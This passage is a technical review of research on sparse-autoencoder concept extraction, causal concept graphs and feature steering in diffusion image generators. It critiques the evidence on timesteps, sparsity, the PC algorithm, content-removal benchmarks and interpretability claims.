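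The labelling step can also select features that are not specific to the concept. Features active in every picture of a cat may respond to fur, or to close-ups of animals in general. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *D-Scope* when they searched SAE dictionaries with text. A search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses of any colour, so they subtract the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. Kong and colleagues describe no such comparison, but they could check whether the cat features are also active in pictures of dogs.

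They also applied the procedure to Flux.1-Schnell, a generator with 12 billion parameters that uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. It produces an image in only four steps, so they trained one SAE for each step, each with 12,288 features and K = 20. For Flux, they report how well the features help remove unwanted content, but not the measurements of noise levels and sparsity they made on Stable Diffusion.

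### Do noisier timesteps carry more abstract concepts?

The procedure treats timestep 899 as the level of wholes and timestep 100 as the level of details. To support this, Kong and colleagues measured the share of the image that the most active features cover, across 1,000 samples. They also generated images from 10,000 prompts, switched off the most active feature at one timestep, and compared the results with the originals. They used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people (0 means identical), and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how similar the images' content was (1 means identical).

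| Timestep | Area covered by the top feature | Average area, top ten features | LPIPS after switching off | CLIP similarity after switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.220 | 0.948 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

Both measurements change as predicted, although the area covered barely differs between the middle and lowest levels. The effect of switching features off is harder to interpret because a change at timestep 899 can grow over most of the denoising process, while at timestep 100 the picture is almost finished. Any early change should therefore have a larger effect, whether or not the feature is abstract. A useful control would be to remove a random direction of the same strength at each timestep. If that effect also shrank as denoising progressed, the measurement would not be evidence about concepts.

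In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied the same generator with SAEs of the same size, trained separately for the first, middle and last steps. They labelled each feature with the objects it overlaps in finished pictures, then used the labels to predict where objects would appear. At the first step, the predicted and actual regions already had an average overlap of about 0.26 (the area they share divided by the area covered by either), although the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The layout was mostly settled by the middle step. In one picture, the region for a church covered the whole building at the middle step but left out its doors and windows at the last, which suggests that these now had their own features, as we would expect if wholes come before parts.

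Their editing results are less clear. They tried to move ten kinds of object into a chosen quarter of the image, where chance would give a 25% success rate. They also tried to make images look like cartoons, paintings or beach scenes, and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the target by any amount.

| Step edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS after style edit |
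|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Last | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Artistic style is fairly abstract and affects the whole picture, so Kong and colleagues' hypothesis would place it at the noisiest level. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that layout comes first and abstract properties such as style emerge later. Their conclusion conflicts with the earlier prompt-switching test, in which a sketch style survived only if the prompt introduced it before the wide eyes. Tinaz and colleagues' comparison may be biased against the first step, because they chose the style features at the middle step and used the features with the closest matching labels at the other steps.

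The early style edits changed the pictures most but were the least successful. The size of a change is therefore a poor measure of how abstract a feature is, which weakens the evidence from switching features off. The area a feature covers is not a reliable measure either. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active across the whole image at every step they studied, including the last, and others that were active only in certain corners or along the edges, whatever the picture showed.

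The order from layout to style can also appear without any change in noise level. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step. They found that one block mainly affects composition, another adds details, and a third handles colour and style. The same SAEs worked on generators that take many steps, and the active features overlapped strongly from one step to the next. This overlap is a reason to doubt that each timestep has its own set of concepts, although a gradual drift could still make the first and last steps very different. The division between blocks may not hold in every model, since Tinaz and colleagues found that layout could be predicted from every block they studied in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

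The SAE's training method also affects how closely its features are tied to particular timesteps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses one dictionary for the whole denoising process in Stable Diffusion 1.5. By one of its measures, 59% of features from one training method were concentrated at particular timesteps, compared with 37% from another.

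There is good evidence that diffusion models determine the layout of a picture before its details. The concept graphs rely on the claim that timesteps correspond to levels of abstraction, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### What happens when K changes?

To test the role of sparsity, Kong and colleagues trained two more SAEs at timestep 500, one with K = 4 and one with K = 100. They generated 100 pictures of pandas and measured how much the features' heatmaps overlapped and what share of the image they covered together.

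| Active features | Overlap (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26.4% ± 17.2 |
| K = 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 47.9% ± 12.5 |
| K = 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37.5% ± 17.3 |

K = 10 has the best average on both measures, but the results vary widely. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 100 images, the difference in overlap between K = 4 and K = 10 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The other differences from K = 10 are probably too large to be due to chance.

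Low overlap does not show that the features are separate concepts, however. A feature that mixed the colour of an eye with its shape could still have a neat heatmap. Features for separate concepts can also overlap heavily. In the disc pictures, size and brightness affect many of the same pixels, so even two features that separated them perfectly would overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that SAEs with too few active features do mix concepts, and K = 10 is low compared with other work. Surkov and colleagues used K = 160 in their best SAEs, which also had 5,120 features.

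The concept graph was dense and hard to interpret with K = 100, and too sparse to account for the picture with K = 4. The researchers take this as evidence that the right amount of sparsity reveals the concepts, but how often each feature appears in the data could produce the same pattern.

The graph might become denser at K = 100 than at K = 10 because there is more evidence about each pair of features, even if the concepts are no more mixed. With K = 10, about 1,400 different features appeared across 1,000 samples. If the 10,000 images used for the graph involve the same number, the average feature is on the list for about 71 of them, and two unrelated features of average frequency would appear together in about 0.5 images. Even a pair that appeared together four times as often as chance predicts would share only two images, which is weak evidence of a link. PC removes an edge whenever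 it fails to detect dependence, so it would tend to remove real links between rare features. With K = 100, each list is presumably ten times as long, and for a fixed number of features, any two would appear together by chance 100 times as often. PC could then detect many more links.

### Where the procedure departs from the theorem

Kong and colleagues say that training K-sparse autoencoders approximates the theorem's sparsity condition. The procedure and the theorem differ in several ways:

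| | Theorem | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What must be sparse | The parents of each concept | The active features at each position |
| What the learner fits | The distribution of captioned images | The activations of a frozen generator |
| Quality of fit | Exact | Approximate |
| Learned variables | One for each true concept | A fixed number, chosen in advance |
| Values | Continuous | On the list or not |
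| Captions | Identify the top level | Absent from the graph |
| Choice of concepts and graph | Together | Concepts first, then the graph |

The first difference matters most because the proof uses the limit on parents to rule out mixed concepts, and K does not limit parents. Suppose one SAE has 100 features for faces, another has 100 for eyes, and every image activates exactly one of each. Both codes are as sparse as possible, but if each kind of face makes some eyes more likely and others less likely, every face feature can be linked to all 100 eye features. Conversely, an SAE with 100 active features could belong to a graph in which each feature has only two links.

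The method finishes training the SAEs before it estimates the graph, so the features do not change if the graph turns out to be dense.

The theorem compares complete models of captioned images, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations of an already trained generator, without any limit on the connections between concepts. If the generator mixes size and brightness nonlinearly, a dictionary of fixed directions may not be able to separate them.

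The fit may also be far from exact. With K = 10, Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 37% and 58% of the variation in the updates that three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 made in response to prompts. A better fit would not be enough by itself, because Xu and colleagues, who trained 150 SAEs on two other image generators, found that an SAE can reconstruct accurately even when its dictionary is largely unused.

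The size of the dictionary is another obstacle. Each SAE for Flux has 12,288 features for 3,072 activations. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible map, and no such map can turn 3,072 numbers into 12,288 that vary freely. Theories of sparse coding can apply to dictionaries this large, but their conditions concern which features are active together, not how many parents a concept has.

The features also lack the smooth densities that the theorem requires, since most of them are exactly zero at most positions. The rows of ones and zeros then record only whether a feature, such as one for ears, was among the top ten. They discard how strongly and where it was active, so they don't provide the slopes that the proof needs. An active feature may be missing from a row because a busy background activated ten others more strongly.

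The procedure uses prompts to generate images and label features, but its graph has no caption variables. The first step of the proof relies on captions, so it has no counterpart in the procedure.

### Why PC is a poor match for a selection model

The PC algorithm assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones, and that the variables did not affect which cases entered the data. The second assumption contradicts the theory, under which natural images have been selected in this way.

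Suppose the bicycle workshop's collection contains photographs of only its working bicycles, so that selection has made wheel size and frame size dependent. Holding "working bicycle" fixed does not remove the dependence, because every bicycle in the photographs works. PC would therefore keep an edge between wheel size and frame size, although neither affects the other. This extra edge would also prevent PC from identifying a more detailed "bicycle" variable as a collider, since that requires two causes with no edge between them. In this example, PC could not recover the selection model even from unlimited data generated by that model.

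Unrecorded common causes are just as likely. Bright light makes a cat's fur look paler and its pupils narrower. If the lists include no feature for light, PC may connect fur and eyes directly. The prompt is an even clearer common cause, because it influences the generator at every timestep. A prompt about a cat activates face features at timestep 899 and eye features at timestep 100, so PC can link them even if neither depends on the other.

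Other algorithms allow for hidden causes and selection. Kong and colleagues cite 1995 work on the problem by Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson. Such methods generally return fewer definite arrows because they consider explanations that PC rules out, so the concept graphs would be less striking but easier to trust.

### Two missing tests

Neither version of the paper tests the procedure on data with known concepts or checks whether the results survive retraining with a different random seed. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody can directly verify assumptions about the unobserved causes of real images, and argue that their success in extracting meaningful hierarchies makes the assumptions plausible. But the hierarchy comes partly from their choice to treat the three timesteps as levels.

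Artificial images would allow a direct test. A program could draw dogs whose ears, fur and muzzle vary, with captions that meet the theorem's conditions for a single visual level. The researchers could train a small diffusion model on these images, apply their procedure unchanged, and measure how well individual features match the three true concepts.

They could then repeat the test with captions in which ears and fur always influence the same variables. The theorem guarantees separate concepts in the first case but not the second. If the procedure did equally well in both, something other than the theorem would have to explain its success. A third set of images, with known parts and wholes, could show how many of PC's edges are correct. Kong and colleagues scored their 2024 algorithm this way on artificial hierarchies.

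To test stability, they could train all three SAEs again with new seeds, rebuild the graph, match the features and count how many edges reappear. This is a more demanding test than comparing dictionaries, because an edge can reappear only if the features at both ends do. If 60% of features reappeared at each level, independently of one another, at most 36% of the edges between two levels could reappear. For a chain of three features, such as face, centre of the face and eyes, the limit would be about 22%. The test would need little compute, since one SAE for Stable Diffusion takes about eight hours to train on a single graphics processor and ten full sets of three would take about ten days.

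## Do the extracted concepts give better editing and steering?

Kong and colleagues argue that if each extracted concept is component-wise identifiable, a user should be able to control it separately from the others. They therefore present their results in image editing and content removal as support for the theory. This support is weak if methods without an identifiability guarantee do just as well, so comparisons with those methods matter more than the scores.

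### Steering at one timestep

To steer a feature, Kong and colleagues change the network's activations x at the timestep whose SAE contains that feature. They build a code v for the chosen feature, decode it into a direction D(v), and add a multiple of that direction:

x′ = x + λD(v)

A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative λ suppresses it. The network then continues denoising from x′. In the paper's examples, steering a "fire" or "mountain" feature changes each scene in a way that suits it, so these features do not seem tied to one kind of picture.

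The timestep matters because an SAE trained at timestep 899 describes only the activations at that step. Kong and colleagues say that steering at every timestep can leave artefacts, which they reduce by steering only at the concept's own level.

### A new cup without the ice

The hierarchy also lets a user combine edits at different levels. For example, in a picture of an iced drink, the high-level feature 2212 covers the whole cup, while the middle-level feature 3372 covers mainly the ice cubes. Steering towards the first and away from the second produces a new cup without ice and keeps the background. Another example uses the same approach for a dog and its crown.

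The order of the edits may explain why this works. Steering the cup feature early makes the network generate a new drink, which may also add ice because the two often appear together in photographs. The later edit can then remove the ice once the shape of the cup is mostly fixed. Kong and colleagues report that conventional methods struggle with this combination of edits and may, for example, replace the drink with a person. But they give only example pictures, without a success rate.

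The causal graph's practical benefit is that it narrows the search for features to edit together, though a user could combine two edits without it by choosing any two features by hand. Kong and colleagues compare their method with the one in *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which scores features by how specific they are to a concept. They say that to replace a rock with a textured tree stump, that method may have to search all features and timesteps twice, once for the stump and once for the texture. With the graph, the second search can cover only the low-level features connected to "tree stump".

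If the stump had ten such neighbours, the search at that level would shrink from 5,120 features to ten. This only helps if the graph contains the right link, and the PC algorithm tends to miss links between rare features. Kong and colleagues do not measure how often the right feature is among the neighbours. They suggest that the two methods could be combined, using the specificity score to check the features that their own method finds.

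### Does the method remove unwanted content best?

The largest comparison concerns nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, and adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Adversarial prompts may look like nonsense but get around a model's safeguards. The score is the percentage of images in which an automatic detector finds nudity.

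The strongest competing methods intervene at different points. MACE changes the generator's weights. TraSCE, from *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), guides each denoising step away from the unwanted concept without changing the weights. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applies an SAE to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator.

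The table also shows image quality on ordinary prompts. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well they match their prompts (higher is better).

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell average | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.8 | 88.10 | 98.70 | 69.70 | 16.71 | 31.3 |
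| MACE | 1.51 | 0.70 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 16.80 | 28.7 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 1.75 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 17.41 | 29.9 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | 0.36 | 7.02 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 18.67 | 30.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.11 | 17.02 | 31.3 |

Kong and colleagues' method leads on I2P and P4D, but MACE has a lower average on Ring-A-Bell, and TraSCE has a lower score on UnlearnDiffAtk. The results are therefore "competitive", as Kong and colleagues write in their table's caption, but not the best on all the benchmarks, as they write elsewhere.

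The paper's table makes the UnlearnDiffAtk result look worse than it probably is. As printed, eight methods beat 2.11. But for seven of the baselines, including MACE, the UnlearnDiffAtk column repeats the I2P number, and the P4D column contains the UnlearnDiffAtk score that Kim and Ghadiyaram report. The columns evidently shifted during copying. The table above therefore uses Kim and Ghadiyaram's figures for MACE, and in their table only TraSCE scores below 2.11.

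Many of these differences are tiny. The percentages imply 285 Ring-A-Bell images, of which the detector flagged three for Kong and colleagues and two for MACE. On UnlearnDiffAtk, they imply three flagged images out of 142, against one for TraSCE. The P4D scores may not come from the same set of prompts, since 0.66% matches one image in 151 but MACE's 2.72% matches four in 147. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* warns that some earlier work did not use the original versions of P4D and Ring-A-Bell.

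The advantage over Kim and Ghadiyaram on Ring-A-Bell is much larger, with three flagged images against 20. But the two methods also intervene in different networks, so this gap does not show that a causal hierarchy helps. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains SAEs with labels to remove concepts, points out that methods working only on the text encoder can be vulnerable to attacks that exploit the generator's deeper representations.

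The best evidence for Kong and colleagues' method is that it combines strong removal with little loss of quality. Its CLIP score on ordinary prompts equals that of the unmodified model, whereas MACE's is 2.6 points lower. But these scores are averages over 10,000 varied pictures, so they could hide damage to a narrow group of related ones, such as people on a beach. Testing specificity would require checking such pictures directly.

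On Flux.1-Schnell, Kong and colleagues compare steering only with the unmodified model. Steering cut detected nudity from 3.08% to 0.94% on I2P, from 51.6% to 7.0% on Ring-A-Bell, from 27.2% to 3.3% on P4D and from 19.7% to 4.9% on UnlearnDiffAtk. The CLIP score barely changed, but FID worsened from 22.89 to 24.40. The experiment shows that the approach works on another architecture, but it doesn't show that one well-chosen timestep is enough, because they suppressed feature 4390 at three of the generator's four steps.

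### Removing an artist's style

Kong and colleagues also tried to remove the styles of Vincent van Gogh and the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each style was still recognisable. The table also shows how much pictures in other styles changed, measured by LPIPS, where lower is better.

| Method | Van Gogh still recognised | Change to other styles | McKernan still recognised | Change to other styles |
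|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 95% | – | 80% | – |
| UCE | 95% | 0.05 | 80% | 0.03 |
| RECE | 80% | 0.08 | 55% | 0.04 |
| Concept Ablation | 65% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.17 |
| SLD-Medium | 95% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.18 |
| SAFREE | 35% | 0.31 | 40% | 0.39 |
| Kong and colleagues | 30% | 0.26 | 35% | 0.20 |

The paper's method removes both styles most often, but changes other pictures more than every rival except SAFREE. The recognition rates for the removed styles are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 images per artist. If so, the method's lead over SAFREE in removal is one image for each style. Its lead over SAFREE in preserving other pictures is larger, especially for McKernan. Removing van Gogh still does some damage to the other styles, which GPT-4o recognised in 88% of cases afterwards, compared with 95% for the unmodified model.

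### Three editing tasks

The editing experiment comes closest to testing the hierarchy because it includes an SAE baseline that doesn't use the hierarchy. The tasks were to add a tabby pattern to a cat's face, add mountains to a landscape, and replace a rock with a textured tree stump. CLIP-I measures how similar the edited picture is to the original, and CLIP-T measures how well it matches the text describing the edit.

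| Task and measure | Standard text-guided model | SAE without hierarchy | SAE with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby pattern, CLIP-I | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Tabby pattern, CLIP-T | 0.27 ± 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 |
| Mountains, CLIP-I | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Mountains, CLIP-T | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Tree stump, CLIP-I | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
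| Tree stump, CLIP-T | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |

The downward arrow beside CLIP-I in the published table is probably a mistake. It would mean that lower is better and that the hierarchical method came last in all three tasks. According to the text, higher scores are better because they show greater fidelity to the original, which makes sense for edits that should preserve the rest of the picture.

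On that reading, the hierarchical method has the highest average CLIP-I in every task and at least ties for the best CLIP-T. The clearest gain is in adding mountains. For the tree stump, the method scores only 0.01 higher than the SAE without hierarchy on CLIP-I, and 0.02 higher on CLIP-T.

A method can easily get a high CLIP-I score by changing the picture very little, and one that returned the original would score 1. CLIP-T should detect this failure, but its values differ by at most 0.02 between methods. Reporting the CLIP-T score of the original pictures would show how much of each method's score comes from the edit.

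The comparison between the two SAE methods tests where to steer, not whether the features are identified, because both use SAE features with the same theoretical shortcomings. If the baseline steers at every timestep, it changes the activations many more times, so its total change may be larger. A better control would steer the same feature at one badly chosen timestep, with λ adjusted to make the edit equally strong.

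### What can heuristic methods do?

Cywiński and Deja get precise control without assigning concepts to levels. They train one SAE on activations from all 50 denoising steps, using one block of the network for styles and another for objects. To find the features for a concept c, they compute a score for each feature i at each timestep t:

score = (feature i's share of total activation with c) − (its share without c)

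A feature that is active in every picture scores near zero, which helps avoid selecting features that respond to any close-up of an animal. The method selects only about two features per object on average. During generation, it multiplies these features by a negative number whenever their activation is above average.

The evaluation uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. It measures how often the method removes the target style or object and how often classifiers still recognise everything else.

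| Target | Removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| Object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% | 94.3% |

The method removes styles effectively and specifically. For objects, it comes second to SalUn, which fine-tunes the generator. When it removes objects, classifiers also no longer recognise the style in almost a quarter of the remaining pictures. The method stays effective when attackers optimise five extra tokens at the start of the prompt to bring the removed concept back.

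Cywiński and Deja intervene at every timestep, yet their style edits leave other content almost untouched, which is evidence against the claim that steering at many timesteps necessarily causes distortion. Choosing specific features and acting only when they are strongly active may be enough to avoid it. But they trained their SAEs on prompts about the benchmark's styles and objects, and removal was less accurate for concepts missing from the training data.

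Kim and Ghadiyaram use an even simpler approach. They encode a phrase that describes the concept with an SAE, decode the result, and add a multiple of the decoded vector to the prompt's representation. Since they use the whole encoding, they don't need to find a single feature for the concept. Their method adds 0.14 seconds to the roughly three seconds it takes to generate an image. In a test with 50 harmless pictures, 22 people preferred the steered version in 44.7% of choices and the original in 44.9%, and had no preference in the rest.

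Their leading I2P score partly reflects prior use of the benchmark, because they trained the SAE on I2P's prompts and used I2P scores to compare steering strengths. The adversarial prompts are a fairer test because they were not in the training data.

Labels offer another way to find useful features. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first trains an SAE without labels, then uses 1,000 real images per concept to learn which features produce a desired edit, such as adding a smile. It measures precision as the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in other attributes, as judged by classifiers. The results below come from 32 face images per attribute.

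| Attribute | Best rival's precision | Precision with one labelled feature |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.36 ± 2.06 | 4.47 ± 2.32 |
| Big nose | 1.04 ± 0.78 | 1.06 ± 0.61 |
| Young | 1.69 ± 1.22 | 1.82 ± 1.12 |
| Beard | 2.06 ± 1.54 | 2.16 ± 1.08 |
| Blond hair | 1.30 ± 1.01 | 1.39 ± 1.21 |

The method has the highest average in all five comparisons, but only the difference for smiling is large. If the spreads are standard deviations across images, that difference is about two standard errors, while the other four are below half a standard error. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary SAE with features chosen without labels, so we cannot tell how much of the precision comes from the labels.

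A second experiment is more informative about identifiability. Editing one feature was more precise than editing several, but a classifier that used only the best smile feature was right 67% of the time, compared with 99% for one that used 16. If smiling were component-wise identified, a single learned variable would contain all the information about it. The features He and colleagues found are therefore useful controls, but they do not behave like identified concepts.

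### Does SAE steering work better for language models?

Language models provide a harder test for SAEs, because a user can often control them just by asking. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

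They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so a method must do well on all three to score highly. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. A method therefore cannot score well by making the model repeat the concept's name and ignore the question.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also performed worse than simpler ways of finding a direction in the activations. One of these, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Another, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. It was the only method of this kind that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 both use labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues needed only 144 per concept.

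Poor labels and poor feature choices explain part of this result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions of SAE features with tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts. They matched features to tags by how well each feature predicted the tag, removed features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

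With these changes, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but they still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions. Their own method also has an advantage, because it tests selected features rather than concepts a user chose in advance. It shows that an SAE contains good steering features, but not that it contains a suitable one for every concept.

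They also found that both sparser and denser SAEs could steer well. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence that an SAE has the right amount of sparsity, although sparsity might still matter for separating concepts that the benchmark does not compare.

More recent methods often combine features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a common approach that compares texts with and without a target behaviour, then uses the differences to choose and weight features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding features similar to the chosen ones steers better than choosing features by these differences alone. If several similar features work better than one, a single feature probably captures only part of the concept. In the face-editing results, however, adding features reduced precision,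 so the best number of features may depend on whether the user wants a strong effect or a narrow one.

### What would show that identifiability improves control?

Removal scores alone cannot show whether a learner has separated nudity from other concepts. Suppose it has mixed nudity equally with an unrelated concept, as the rotated disc variables mixed size and brightness. Steering then has a weaker effect on nudity, but a user can make up for this by increasing the strength by 41%. The detector would then give the same removal score, even though every edit also changed the unrelated concept.

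A suitable experiment must therefore measure side effects and compare edits that change the target by the same amount. It should also hold fixed the generator, the images, the timestep, the number of features each edit changes, and how accurately the learned variables reconstruct the activations. Otherwise, a better result might come from gentler steering or a better SAE.

The artificial dog pictures suggested for testing the extraction procedure could also test control. Researchers would train two models of the same kind on the same images, the first with captions that meet the theorem's conditions and the second with captions that do not, and check that both fit equally well. They would need a learner that follows the theorem more closely than the SAE procedure does. They would then change the ears by a set amount and measure how much the fur and muzzle change. If identifiability improves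 control, the first model should show smaller side effects, including when training is repeated with a different random seed.

Each method must also get the same amount of labelling. For example, both models and a difference-in-means baseline could receive the same few pictures with labels for the ears. In the identified model, the labels only need to show which variable controls the ears, but in the other model they must also show how to change the ears without changing the fur. Labels for the ears alone may not be enough for that. Identifiability should therefore help most when labels are scarce, and its advantage might disappear once every concept has plenty of them.

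In related work on sparse shift autoencoders, better recovery of the concepts did not always improve steering. For image generators, none of the comparisons above separates the effect of identifiability from the effects of feature choice, timestep and steering strength.

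## Does an identified concept explain the model's own computation?

Someone who only wants to edit pictures can judge a concept by the results, but explaining how a generator makes its pictures requires knowing which quantities the network computes and uses. The identifiability theorems concern the factors behind the data, so a learner could recover all of those factors without explaining how the network works.

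### Data factors and model variables

Suppose a collection contains discs in 100 sizes and 100 shades, with every combination equally common, and two generators reproduce it exactly. The first picks a size and a shade at random, then draws the disc. The second stores all 10,000 pictures in a shuffled list, picks a position at random and outputs the picture there.

If a theorem identifies size and shade from such pictures, it does so for both generators, because their pictures have the same distribution. But only the first generator uses size to make a picture. In the second, the list number determines the size, so an analyst with the list could work out the size from the number, but no part of the computation depends on size.

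The same reasoning applies to any generator. Models that generate the same data distribution can work in different ways. A concept identified from that distribution is the same for all of them, so we can't use it to tell which one produced the pictures.

An identified concept explains the model's own computation if the generator has the structure that the theorem assumes. If the generator samples the concepts first and everything later depends only on them, its latent variables are steps in its computation, so a theorem about them applies to that computation too. Kong and colleagues' procedure does not guarantee this, because it trains SAEs on an already trained network that may compute its images in some other way.

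A feature can match a data factor perfectly and still play no part in the model's computation. Suppose the first generator also copies the size into an activation that no later layer reads. An SAE has to reconstruct that activation, so it may learn a feature for size, but switching the feature off would not change the output. A network may also rely on variables that are not factors of any photograph, such as the amount of noise remaining at each timestep, which a diffusion model has to take into account.

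Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Pick a size, pick a shade, draw the disc" is behaviourally faithful to both generators but explanatorily faithful only to the first. An interpretation that is faithful to what the model actually computes has to meet the second standard.

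### Three grades of evidence

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires experiments on the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible evidence into three grades taken from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Its example is a language model that refuses some requests.

| Grade | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
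|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | An analyst can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, would different activations have led to refusal? | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

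Evidence of one grade does not establish a claim of a higher grade. Suppose steering raises the number of refusals from 40 to 70 in a set of 100 prompts. It may have turned 30 harmful answers into refusals and changed nothing else. It may also have turned all 60 answers into refusals and made the model answer 30 prompts it had refused before. The average refusal rate is the same in both cases.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about particular activations, because an engineer can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only one activation. Claims about concepts, such as "if the face had been wider, the eyes would have been further apart", are harder to test. Someone must decide which change in the activations counts as widening the face,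 and what should stay fixed.

By this scheme, Kong and colleagues' heatmaps and concept graphs are associations, while their experiments that steer features or switch them off are interventions. The interventions show that some features affect the picture, which a heatmap cannot show. But according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, successful steering shows only that the output can be controlled this way. The steering direction may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. There would be better evidence that the feature is a variable in the model's own computation if it had the same specific effect on unfamiliar inputs, and if its effects combined with those of other features as the proposed explanation predicts.

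A review of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models examined how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Each claim received one grade for its method and another for its wording. For 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid ratings, the wording received a higher grade than the method.

This figure depends heavily on which language model does the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings, with some human checking. When seven models, including Opus, repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The rating rules are also disputable. They treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the same paper's checklist for researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist's definition, some of the gaps would disappear. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable.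 The review is better evidence that words like "encodes" have no settled meaning in this field.

### Different tasks need different grades of identifiability

A claim also needs a suitable grade of identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose a minimum for each of three tasks:

| Task | Proposed minimum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Linear, allowing a shift | Sorting discs into large and small |
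| Steering | Block | Changing everything about the background |
| Knowledge editing | Component-wise | Correcting one stored fact and leaving the others alone |

The linear grade is enough for classification because a linear classifier trained on labelled examples can still recover size from mixed variables, as with the rotated discs.

The proposal for steering is less general, because changing one member of a block by itself requires component-wise identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave open which grades of identifiability are enough in practice.

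They also describe component-wise identifiability as the strongest grade, which includes the others. This is true if the learned variables differ from the true ones only in order and scale. But Kong and colleagues' version also allows each learned variable to be an unevenly stretched version of the true one. If the learned variable for size is the cube of the true size, the rule "size plus brightness is above 1" is curved in the learned variables, so a linear classifier may get it wrong. Their guarantee is therefore better suited to controlling single concepts than to classifying pictures by a combination of them.

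Explanation is not one of the three tasks. Each grade measures how closely the learned variables match a set of true variables, and to explain the model's computation, those true variables must be the ones the model uses. Recovering the data factors component-wise would not be enough, as the generator with the shuffled list shows.

### Is success on a task enough?

On a pragmatic view, researchers do not need to find the true variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute a version of this view to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for judging methods by their performance on test tasks where success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal. This avoids the weakness of internal measures such as reconstruction error, which can be low even when a dictionary has the wrong features.

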